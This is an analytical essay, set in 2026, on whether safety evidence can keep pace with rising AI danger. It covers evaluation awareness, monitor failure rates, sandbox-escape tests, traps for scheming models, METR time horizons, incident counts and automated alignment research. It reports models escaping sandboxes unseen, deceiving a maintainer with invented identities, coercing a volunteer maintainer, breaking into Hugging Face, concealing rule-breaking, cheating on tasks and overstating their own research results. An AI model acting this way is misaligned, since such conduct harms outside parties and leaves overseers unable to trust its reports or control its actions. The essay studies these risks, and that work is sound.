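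Financial Express also reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may behave better, but part of the difference could come from less informative reasoning. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions were clearer about what was off limits.

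Letting a monitor read more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help it catch violations. In one AISI simulation, a monitoring model missed 19 percent of Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also read the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. In other experiments, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions did not.

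AISI also asked models to try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it succeeded in about 16 percent of all runs. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts. These rates measure what a model can do when asked, not how likely it is to do so unasked.

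AISI predicted in May, partly from 25 expert interviews, that oversight would become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

### Deciding in advance what would count

People who interpret each result after they have seen it can easily find a way to keep their opinion. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to avoid this by forecasting how he would change his mind. In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), he estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming. He wanted to know how far future evidence was likely to resolve this uncertainty before such systems arrived.

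In any such forecast, today's estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, a tester might start with a 25 percent estimate that the model is unsafe. If unsafe models never recognize the test, the estimate has a 76 percent chance of falling to 7 percent and a 24 percent chance of rising to 84 percent. If they always recognize it, the estimate has a 94 percent chance of falling to 24 percent and a 6 percent chance of rising to 40 percent. Both cases average 25 percent, but the tester should expect to learn very little in the second.

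Nobody can safely stage the situation that matters most for studying scheming. Carlsmith's *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* discusses this difficulty, which Holden Karnofsky called the King Lear problem, after the king who learns which of his daughters are loyal only when he has given away his power. Carlsmith considers it a serious obstacle but sees ways to make progress.

One approach is to study the parts of scheming separately. A schemer has to understand its own situation, have goals that extend beyond the task on which training rewards it, and seek that reward as a way to gain power later. Researchers can look for each part in weaker models or create it deliberately. The evidence becomes more realistic in stages: a model is capable of a behavior, researchers can induce it, it appears in normal training, and finally it appears despite training designed to prevent it.

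Carlsmith also proposes traps, which offer a model a false opportunity to misbehave. Developers could train one model to distinguish real situations from simulated ones and another to make the simulations more convincing. Even a trap that fails to fool a scheming model may force it to spend effort checking whether an opportunity is real. An "honest test" gives a model resources and freedom in a secure environment without deceiving it, in the hope that it will prefer openly pursuing its goals there to waiting.

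Since then, researchers have seen some of the parts of scheming. A schemer needs to understand its situation, and evaluation awareness is one form of that understanding. Better unwritten reasoning would make it easier to plan without leaving a record. In AISI's tests in the summer of 2026, a model invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* quotes AISI as saying that it had never seen autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But the model was deceiving outsiders to complete a task, which is different from hiding goals from its developers.

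Other observations lower the estimate. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that the first models plausibly capable of scheming were reassuring in ways that theorists had not publicly predicted. For example, models learn from human text, so they may reason in relatively benign, human ways, though the essay acknowledges evidence against this as well. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term strategic deception. A competent schemer might have produced the same results, so this finding should lower Greenblatt's 25 percent only slightly. Researchers have learned much more about models' ability to scheme than about their inclination to do so.

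### Evidence that is harder to fake

Some methods are less vulnerable to evaluation awareness. When OpenAI replayed real chats in its Deployment Simulation, models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real use. The method is more vulnerable when used on agents, because simulated tool replies may contain inconsistencies that stronger models notice.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule, tried to hide it, and described the cover-up as harmless tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that internal signals associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its task by improper means and had no hidden goal of its own. Internal evidence can therefore reveal something that a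 model's own account hides, but this example doesn't establish how often the method would miss a better-hidden motive.

Developers are also catching some misconduct much faster. The incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 took at least several days to detect, and some took months. In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet without permission. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new safeguards, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew about the incident.

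## How fast the danger grows

Even a perfectly reliable test would show only how dangerous a model is now. Whether safety evidence can stay ahead of the danger also depends on how fast the danger rises from one model to the next. Forecasters usually track capability because they can measure it, but capability is only one of the things that determine how dangerous a model is.

### What the hazard consists of

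For a loss of control, the monthly hazard is roughly the product of four factors: the number of opportunities for a catastrophic action, the AI system's propensity to take one, the chance that it is capable enough to succeed if nobody interferes, and the chance that safeguards and outside defenders fail to stop it. The number of opportunities depends on how much access and autonomy people give AI systems. For misuse, the propensity is the share of opportunities in which a user wants to do serious harm and the model complies.

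Suppose AI systems have a million opportunities a month, the propensity is one in a million, one attempt in 100 is competent enough to succeed, and defenses fail one time in ten. The hazard is then 0.1 percent a month. A year later, the systems have ten times as many opportunities, and their attempts are four times as likely to be competent enough to succeed. But better training has cut the propensity by a factor of ten, and defenses fail half as often. Multiplying the changes gives 10 × 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2, so the hazard has doubled to 0.2 percent a month. Someone who tracked only capability would think it had quadrupled, and someone who tracked only propensity would think it had fallen by 90 percent.

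In the equation h = b · exp(−S), access and capability raise the unprotected hazard b, while better training and safeguards add to safety knowledge S. The factors also affect one another. For example, a company that sees its model behaving well will probably give it more access, which cancels part of the gain in safety.

### The length of tasks that models complete

The most widely used measure of capability growth is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model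 takes, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 (measured) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

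The intervals are wide because the best models can do almost everything in the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to put an upper limit on its ability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR tested Mythos Preview, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the test were long enough to take humans 16 hours or more.

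METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days on the old set of tasks and 89 days on a larger set. Changing the tasks therefore raised the estimated growth from 10-fold to 17-fold a year. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, or about sevenfold growth a year. It also argues that the data fit both steady exponential growth and a rising growth rate.

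The growth rate of AI time horizons is still better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used stronger human experts for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time, and the reanalysis could not rule this out.

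In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding, where a computer can check the answer.

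Time horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released about their employees' use of AI. He found that models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's tests, Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of about 4 hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

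But performance on real work is also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Employees may have changed which tasks they assigned, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

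The better measure of danger depends on the type of catastrophe. Attackers can see immediately whether they have broken into a computer, so cyberattacks resemble METR's checkable tasks. Taking and keeping control of a society would require far more judgment, so the lower numbers from real work are probably more relevant to that risk.

### How often models misbehave

Models of the same period differ widely in their propensity to misbehave. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

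The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, or more than six doublings. If time horizons double every four months, they take about two years to grow that much. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are also among the most capable public models, so greater capability does not have to bring more misconduct. A developer's training choices can affect this factor as much as years of progress affect capability.

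A low rate on one set of tests is weak evidence about other situations. In AISI's tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations by taking a prohibited action or one outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When questioned afterward, models often did not admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

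In August, AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models that had internet access and no filters against cyber misuse. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions. The most serious was an attempt to get a real maintainer to accept malicious code. Most of the misconduct came from an agent that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Scientific American. AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive, so the results do not show how often models would act this way in ordinary use. They also do not measure a tendency to seize power.

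### Safeguards, attackers and defenders

Developers have added safeguards as capability has grown. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra protections because the models might provide dangerous information about making weapons. The companies could not prove that the models posed this danger, but they could not rule it out.

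Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. In testing, it discovered and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's browser. OpenAI responded by limiting the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

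Other safeguards have become weaker. In AISI's latest sandbox tests, a monitor with access only to actions missed Claude Mythos 5.2's escapes at least three times as often as it missed those of earlier models. A developer's protection against its own agents can therefore weaken while its protection against dangerous requests improves.

Outside defenders can use the same models as attackers, and the outcome often depends on who is faster. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early and many people feared that attackers using AI would move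 faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation, though five days is a short time to judge by. AI helped the defenders find the flaws first, but criminals with the same models could have found them before the defenders did.

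A software fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions reveals where the flaw was. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how its researchers had Claude do this with a flaw that Apple had already fixed in the core of its operating system. Claude analyzed and reproduced the flaw autonomously. If attackers no longer need a specialist for this work, people who install updates slowly are in more danger.

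### What incident counts can measure

Counts of actual harm seem to combine all four factors, but they also depend on who looks for harm and who reports it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which AI agents exceeded their authority or deceived people. It sorts them into four tiers of severity by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from cases where keeping the agent within its task would have been enough to cases where the agent resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. METR relies mostly on public reports, so it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept private or never noticed.

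The number of reported incidents is the number that happened, times the share that someone detected, times the share of those that someone disclosed. If companies detect twice as large a share as before and disclose one and a half times as large a share, the count triples even if the number of actual incidents stays the same. This problem affects the record for the summer of 2026, when Anthropic found its break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The count can also understate the growth in incidents, because monitors will catch a smaller share of them if models get better at avoiding detection.

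More use also produces more incidents. At OpenAI, the work agents do each day per researcher has grown elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the agents misbehaved half as often per day of work, they would still cause more than five times as many incidents per researcher. The incident rate per day of work is the better measure of whether models are improving, but the monthly hazard depends on the total number of incidents.

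A simple count also gives very different events equal weight. Anthropic describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This attempt at coercion is a more informative warning about loss of control than many cases of careless file deletion.

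### Whether growth is speeding up

AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, so future growth may be faster than past rates suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This acceleration could be a one-time change. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power and spending on it could no longer grow so fast.

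Recent results from Anthropic suggest a more lasting cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's analysis of the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

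METR also warned that the measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

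Other companies' figures show less change. OpenAI's version of Epoch's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

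In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. His claim and the October report could both be right if the gains came after the report's measurements, or if he meant that AI was helping a great deal but had not changed the overall rate. The report is better evidence about the rate because it compares measurements over time.

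The AI Futures Project changed its view sharply after METR's investigation of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the investigation that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

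Their methods mostly agree. Extending the recent trend in AI systems' research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them give mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. But much of this evidence comes from one company, and several of the methods share the same estimate of that company's acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and acknowledge that their modeling may contain errors.

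Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already seemed much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, measures more directly how much newer models help. People who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

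If the unprotected hazard grew twice as fast, the actual hazard could rise instead of fall. In the favorable example from the beginning, the unprotected hazard doubled every 6 months and knowledge halved the hazard every 4 months, so the actual hazard halved every year. If the unprotected hazard instead doubles every 3 months and learning does not speed up, the actual hazard doubles every year.

### The case that danger spreads slowly

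The danger need not grow as fast as AI improves in the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting them. They expect adoption to be slow, because organizations have to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because companies and regulators want evidence first. They think the important question is how much power people give an AI system to change things in the world, and this power does not automatically grow with the system's intelligence. They also expect poorly controlled AI to be too unreliable to make commercial sense.

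On this view, the access AI is given limits the hazard even if its capability grows tenfold a year. Society would have years of experience with AI in minor roles before it gave AI important ones, and could strengthen its defenses in the meantime.

Some later evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In May 2026, Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described companies that hesitated to hand work to agents despite record test results. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect the large gap between METR's tests and real work at OpenAI and Google, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

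Other evidence suggests that adoption is fast and getting faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he examined. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of revenue, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Revenue is an imperfect measure of access. People are also giving agents more freedom. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the growing use of agents that can run code, change files and use outside services directly, while a chatbot could only describe these actions.

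The more serious problem for the argument is that some of the danger does not depend on wide adoption. During an OpenAI evaluation, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI developers are the first to use each new model, and they have strong reasons to give it access to their code and computers. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Criminals and spies also adopt AI without waiting for regulators, and Anthropic saw every class of attacker it investigated take up largely autonomous attacks within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for AI in hospitals and power stations, but much less so for AI companies and attackers.

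### Smooth progress and sudden danger

Danger can also rise suddenly while capability improves smoothly. Suppose that a catastrophic attack takes 100 steps, that a model has the same chance of error at each step, and that one uncorrected error ruins the attack. If each new generation makes half as many errors, its chance of completing the attack rises as follows.

| Chance of error at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
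|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 28% |
| 0.625% | 53% |

Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, but the first makes success more than 200 times as likely, while the last makes it less than twice as likely. So the unprotected hazard need not double at the same rate as the time horizon. Models that can notice and correct their own errors would be more likely to succeed at every stage, but long attacks would still become feasible later and more abruptly than short ones.

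A race between attackers and defenders can produce an even sharper change. If website owners install a fix within 5 days and attackers need 40 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the attackers are too late. They are still too late if AI cuts their time to 20 days, or even 10. But if it falls to 2.5 days, every site that takes the full 5 days to install the fix is exposed for half of that time. Defenders would have seen no increase in successful attacks until then, although their margin had been shrinking. They could restore that margin by installing fixes faster, and AI might help them do so.

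Encryption has a similar threshold, because a method can protect secrets completely until someone finds a practical way to break it. In December 2026, Zvi's *AI #197* reported that three US government offices had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies and the government urged a rapid change to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Replacing encryption throughout the economy takes a long time, so the work has to start well before anyone can break the old methods.

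Counting completed attacks gives little warning of such a threshold. In the 100-step example, 10,000 staged attempts by the weakest model would probably include no successes, while 10,000 by its successor would include about 59. Testers would learn more by recording how many steps each attempt completes. The weakest model would complete about nine steps on average before its first error and its successor about 19, so testers could see the trend well before the first complete attack.

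## Whether stronger models speed up safety research

Faster capability growth makes AI more dangerous, but it may also help researchers make AI safer. Stronger models show behaviors that weaker ones lack, so researchers can study those behaviors. Some safety methods are also hard to test on weak models. For example, testing a monitor meant to catch sabotage requires a model capable of sabotage. Models can also increasingly do research. If these effects are large, slowing AI development would also slow the growth of safety knowledge.

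### How much safety research needs a frontier model

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that safety research has to be done on frontier systems, which requires an institution that can work with large models and still put safety first. It gave this argument as a major reason for its existence. OpenAI wrote the same year that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once the system that people are trying to make safe exists. Critics reply that theory and older models are enough for most safety work, and that companies use the argument to excuse building stronger models for profit. On this view, a pause would give safety researchers time to catch up.

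An analysis from 2026 compared both views with the published research. Its author used three annual reviews of the field to collect 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored how much each one's central result depended on frontier models, from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means the result needed no experiments on AI models, as with a mathematical proof. A 2 means weaker or older models were sufficient. A 3 means stronger models materially improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the central finding. A 4 means the result required a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 of the papers and posts and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

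| Role of frontier models | Score | All 477 contributions | 96 most-cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed | 1 or 2 | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped | 3 | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Needed | 4 | 2.7% | 7.3% |

One study of blackmail by AI agents received a 3. It tested frontier models, but a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1, also resorted to blackmail in 79 percent of the main trials. The papers with the most citations per year depended more on strong models, though few needed a frontier model.

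Scores differed widely between fields. All 43 theoretical papers scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5 percent of the papers on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Among papers on evaluating models, 62.5 percent scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring models had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9 percent.

The author checked only ten of the scores by hand. Five matched and five were off by one level. None of the disagreements involved a 4, so the check doesn't show how accurately the model identified work that needed a frontier model. But when the author rewrote the instructions to favor one view or the other, the share of 4s in a sample of 100 never exceeded 5 percent.

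### Why publications can't show what a slowdown would do

The analysis is good evidence that a pause would not stop most safety research. It can't show how much a pause would slow that research, partly because what counts as "frontier" changes over time. Researchers who use a two-year-old model still depend on the progress that produced it. The share of contributions scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88 percent before 2023 to about 61 percent in 2023, perhaps because capable chat models had become available. During a pause, researchers could keep studying existing models, and the pause would slow their work only once they began to run out of useful questions about those models.

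Publications also leave out research that nobody did. An academic without access to a frontier model will usually choose a question that doesn't require one, so low dependence may partly reflect limited access. Publications also omit problems that only future models will have and unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence is probably highest.

Counting papers also gives each one the same weight, however much it adds to safety knowledge. The 13 contributions that needed a frontier model could have reduced the hazard much less than the 307 that didn't, or they could have reduced it more. A slowdown would also change more than access to new models. Companies might move staff and computing power to safety, as OpenAI did during its security sprint, or they might lose the revenue that pays for the research.

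### The capability loop and the safety loop

The third way stronger models might help, by doing research themselves, could matter much more than the other two. Joe Carlsmith wants people to use AI labor to strengthen what he calls the three security factors: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable systems, which are better at building their own successors. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can trust strengthen the security factors, so developers can safely build more capable systems and use those for further safety work. Carlsmith is most afraid of scenarios in which the capability loop accelerates rapidly while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor.

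Carlsmith's hope rests on a range of capability in which AI systems are useful for safety work but can't yet disempower humanity. He thinks an AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. So for some time before any loss of control, somebody will probably have AI systems that could do this research. This is a plausible reason to think the range exists, but AI systems may pass through it quickly, and developers may fail to get good research out of them.

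If AI speeds up both loops by the same factor, the faster loop stays faster. In the earlier example, where the unprotected hazard doubled every 4 months and knowledge halved the hazard every 6, the actual hazard doubled every year. Doubling both rates would make it double every 6 months. In the favorable example, with the two rates swapped, the hazard would halve every 6 months instead of every year.

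But AI may speed up capability research more than safety research. Suppose agents do certain tasks ten times as fast as people and can't help with the rest. If those tasks make up 80 percent of capability research, a 10-month project takes 2.8 months, a speed-up of about 3.6. If they make up only half of safety research, a 10-month project takes 5.5 months, a speed-up of about 1.8. In the favorable example, the hazard would then double about every 7 months instead of halving every year. The shares are invented, but they show how AI could accelerate safety research considerably and still leave it further behind capability research.

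### Agents as AI researchers

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. Agents have been less impressive in tests of whether they can do a whole research project by themselves.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents tried to match a recent discovery they had never seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. A generous assessment would put GPT-5.6 Sol at 35 percent, but its method made training significantly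 slower.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning showed they knew this was misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Even models that knew the human method did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

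In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, let Claude Opus 4.8 work on each for six days with $3,000 of model use and additional computing power, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question came from AISI and concerned the personas that language models adopt. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

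The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the human authors, then abandoned them after small and poorly designed tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't rethink the projects. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, although it used up its budget in about two days.

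Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may also have lowered its result in Epoch AI's test.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up a company's research without completing whole projects. People can choose the questions and leave the engineering to agents. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Safety research can gain from the same division of labor, but only to the extent that engineering holds it back.

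### Agents as alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. The company has supported two trials, both on problems with measurable answers.

In the first, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people trying to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The score was the percentage of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the strong model at its best possible that the training closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in seven days. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

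The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, closing 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its regular training system. The agents also cheated. One skipped the teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

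Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Each team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one of ten failures, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. The teams had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved a small model's scores on several tests without significantly reducing its general abilities. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

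For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in most cases, to staged conversations designed to provoke misconduct. Improving the score on a single test did not produce results that generalized, which fits the earlier finding by Kutasov and colleagues that training on cases close to one test may not help elsewhere.

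Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and benefited from luck. But agents can make that many attempts cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

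Another experiment came closer to the safety loop that Carlsmith hopes for. Claude Sonnet 5 trained a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The training used only about 2,400 examples.

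This result is impressive, but less so than the two scores suggest. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. The early version had also already received some alignment training. The two models were only 2 points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, which is about seven weeks of progress at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 14 points a year, so the result doesn't show that a model could align a much stronger successor.

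These agents did much better than those in Epoch AI's test, probably because the tasks rewarded different things. Epoch AI asked for a new technique that could beat a strong existing one, whereas these agents mostly refined known methods. For example, 98 percent of their attempts to reduce flattery used the same basic approach, taken from earlier research. So agents can already speed up safety work where people have defined the failure and know roughly how to treat it, but there is much less evidence that they can find the new ideas that harder problems may require.

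### Why safety research may speed up less

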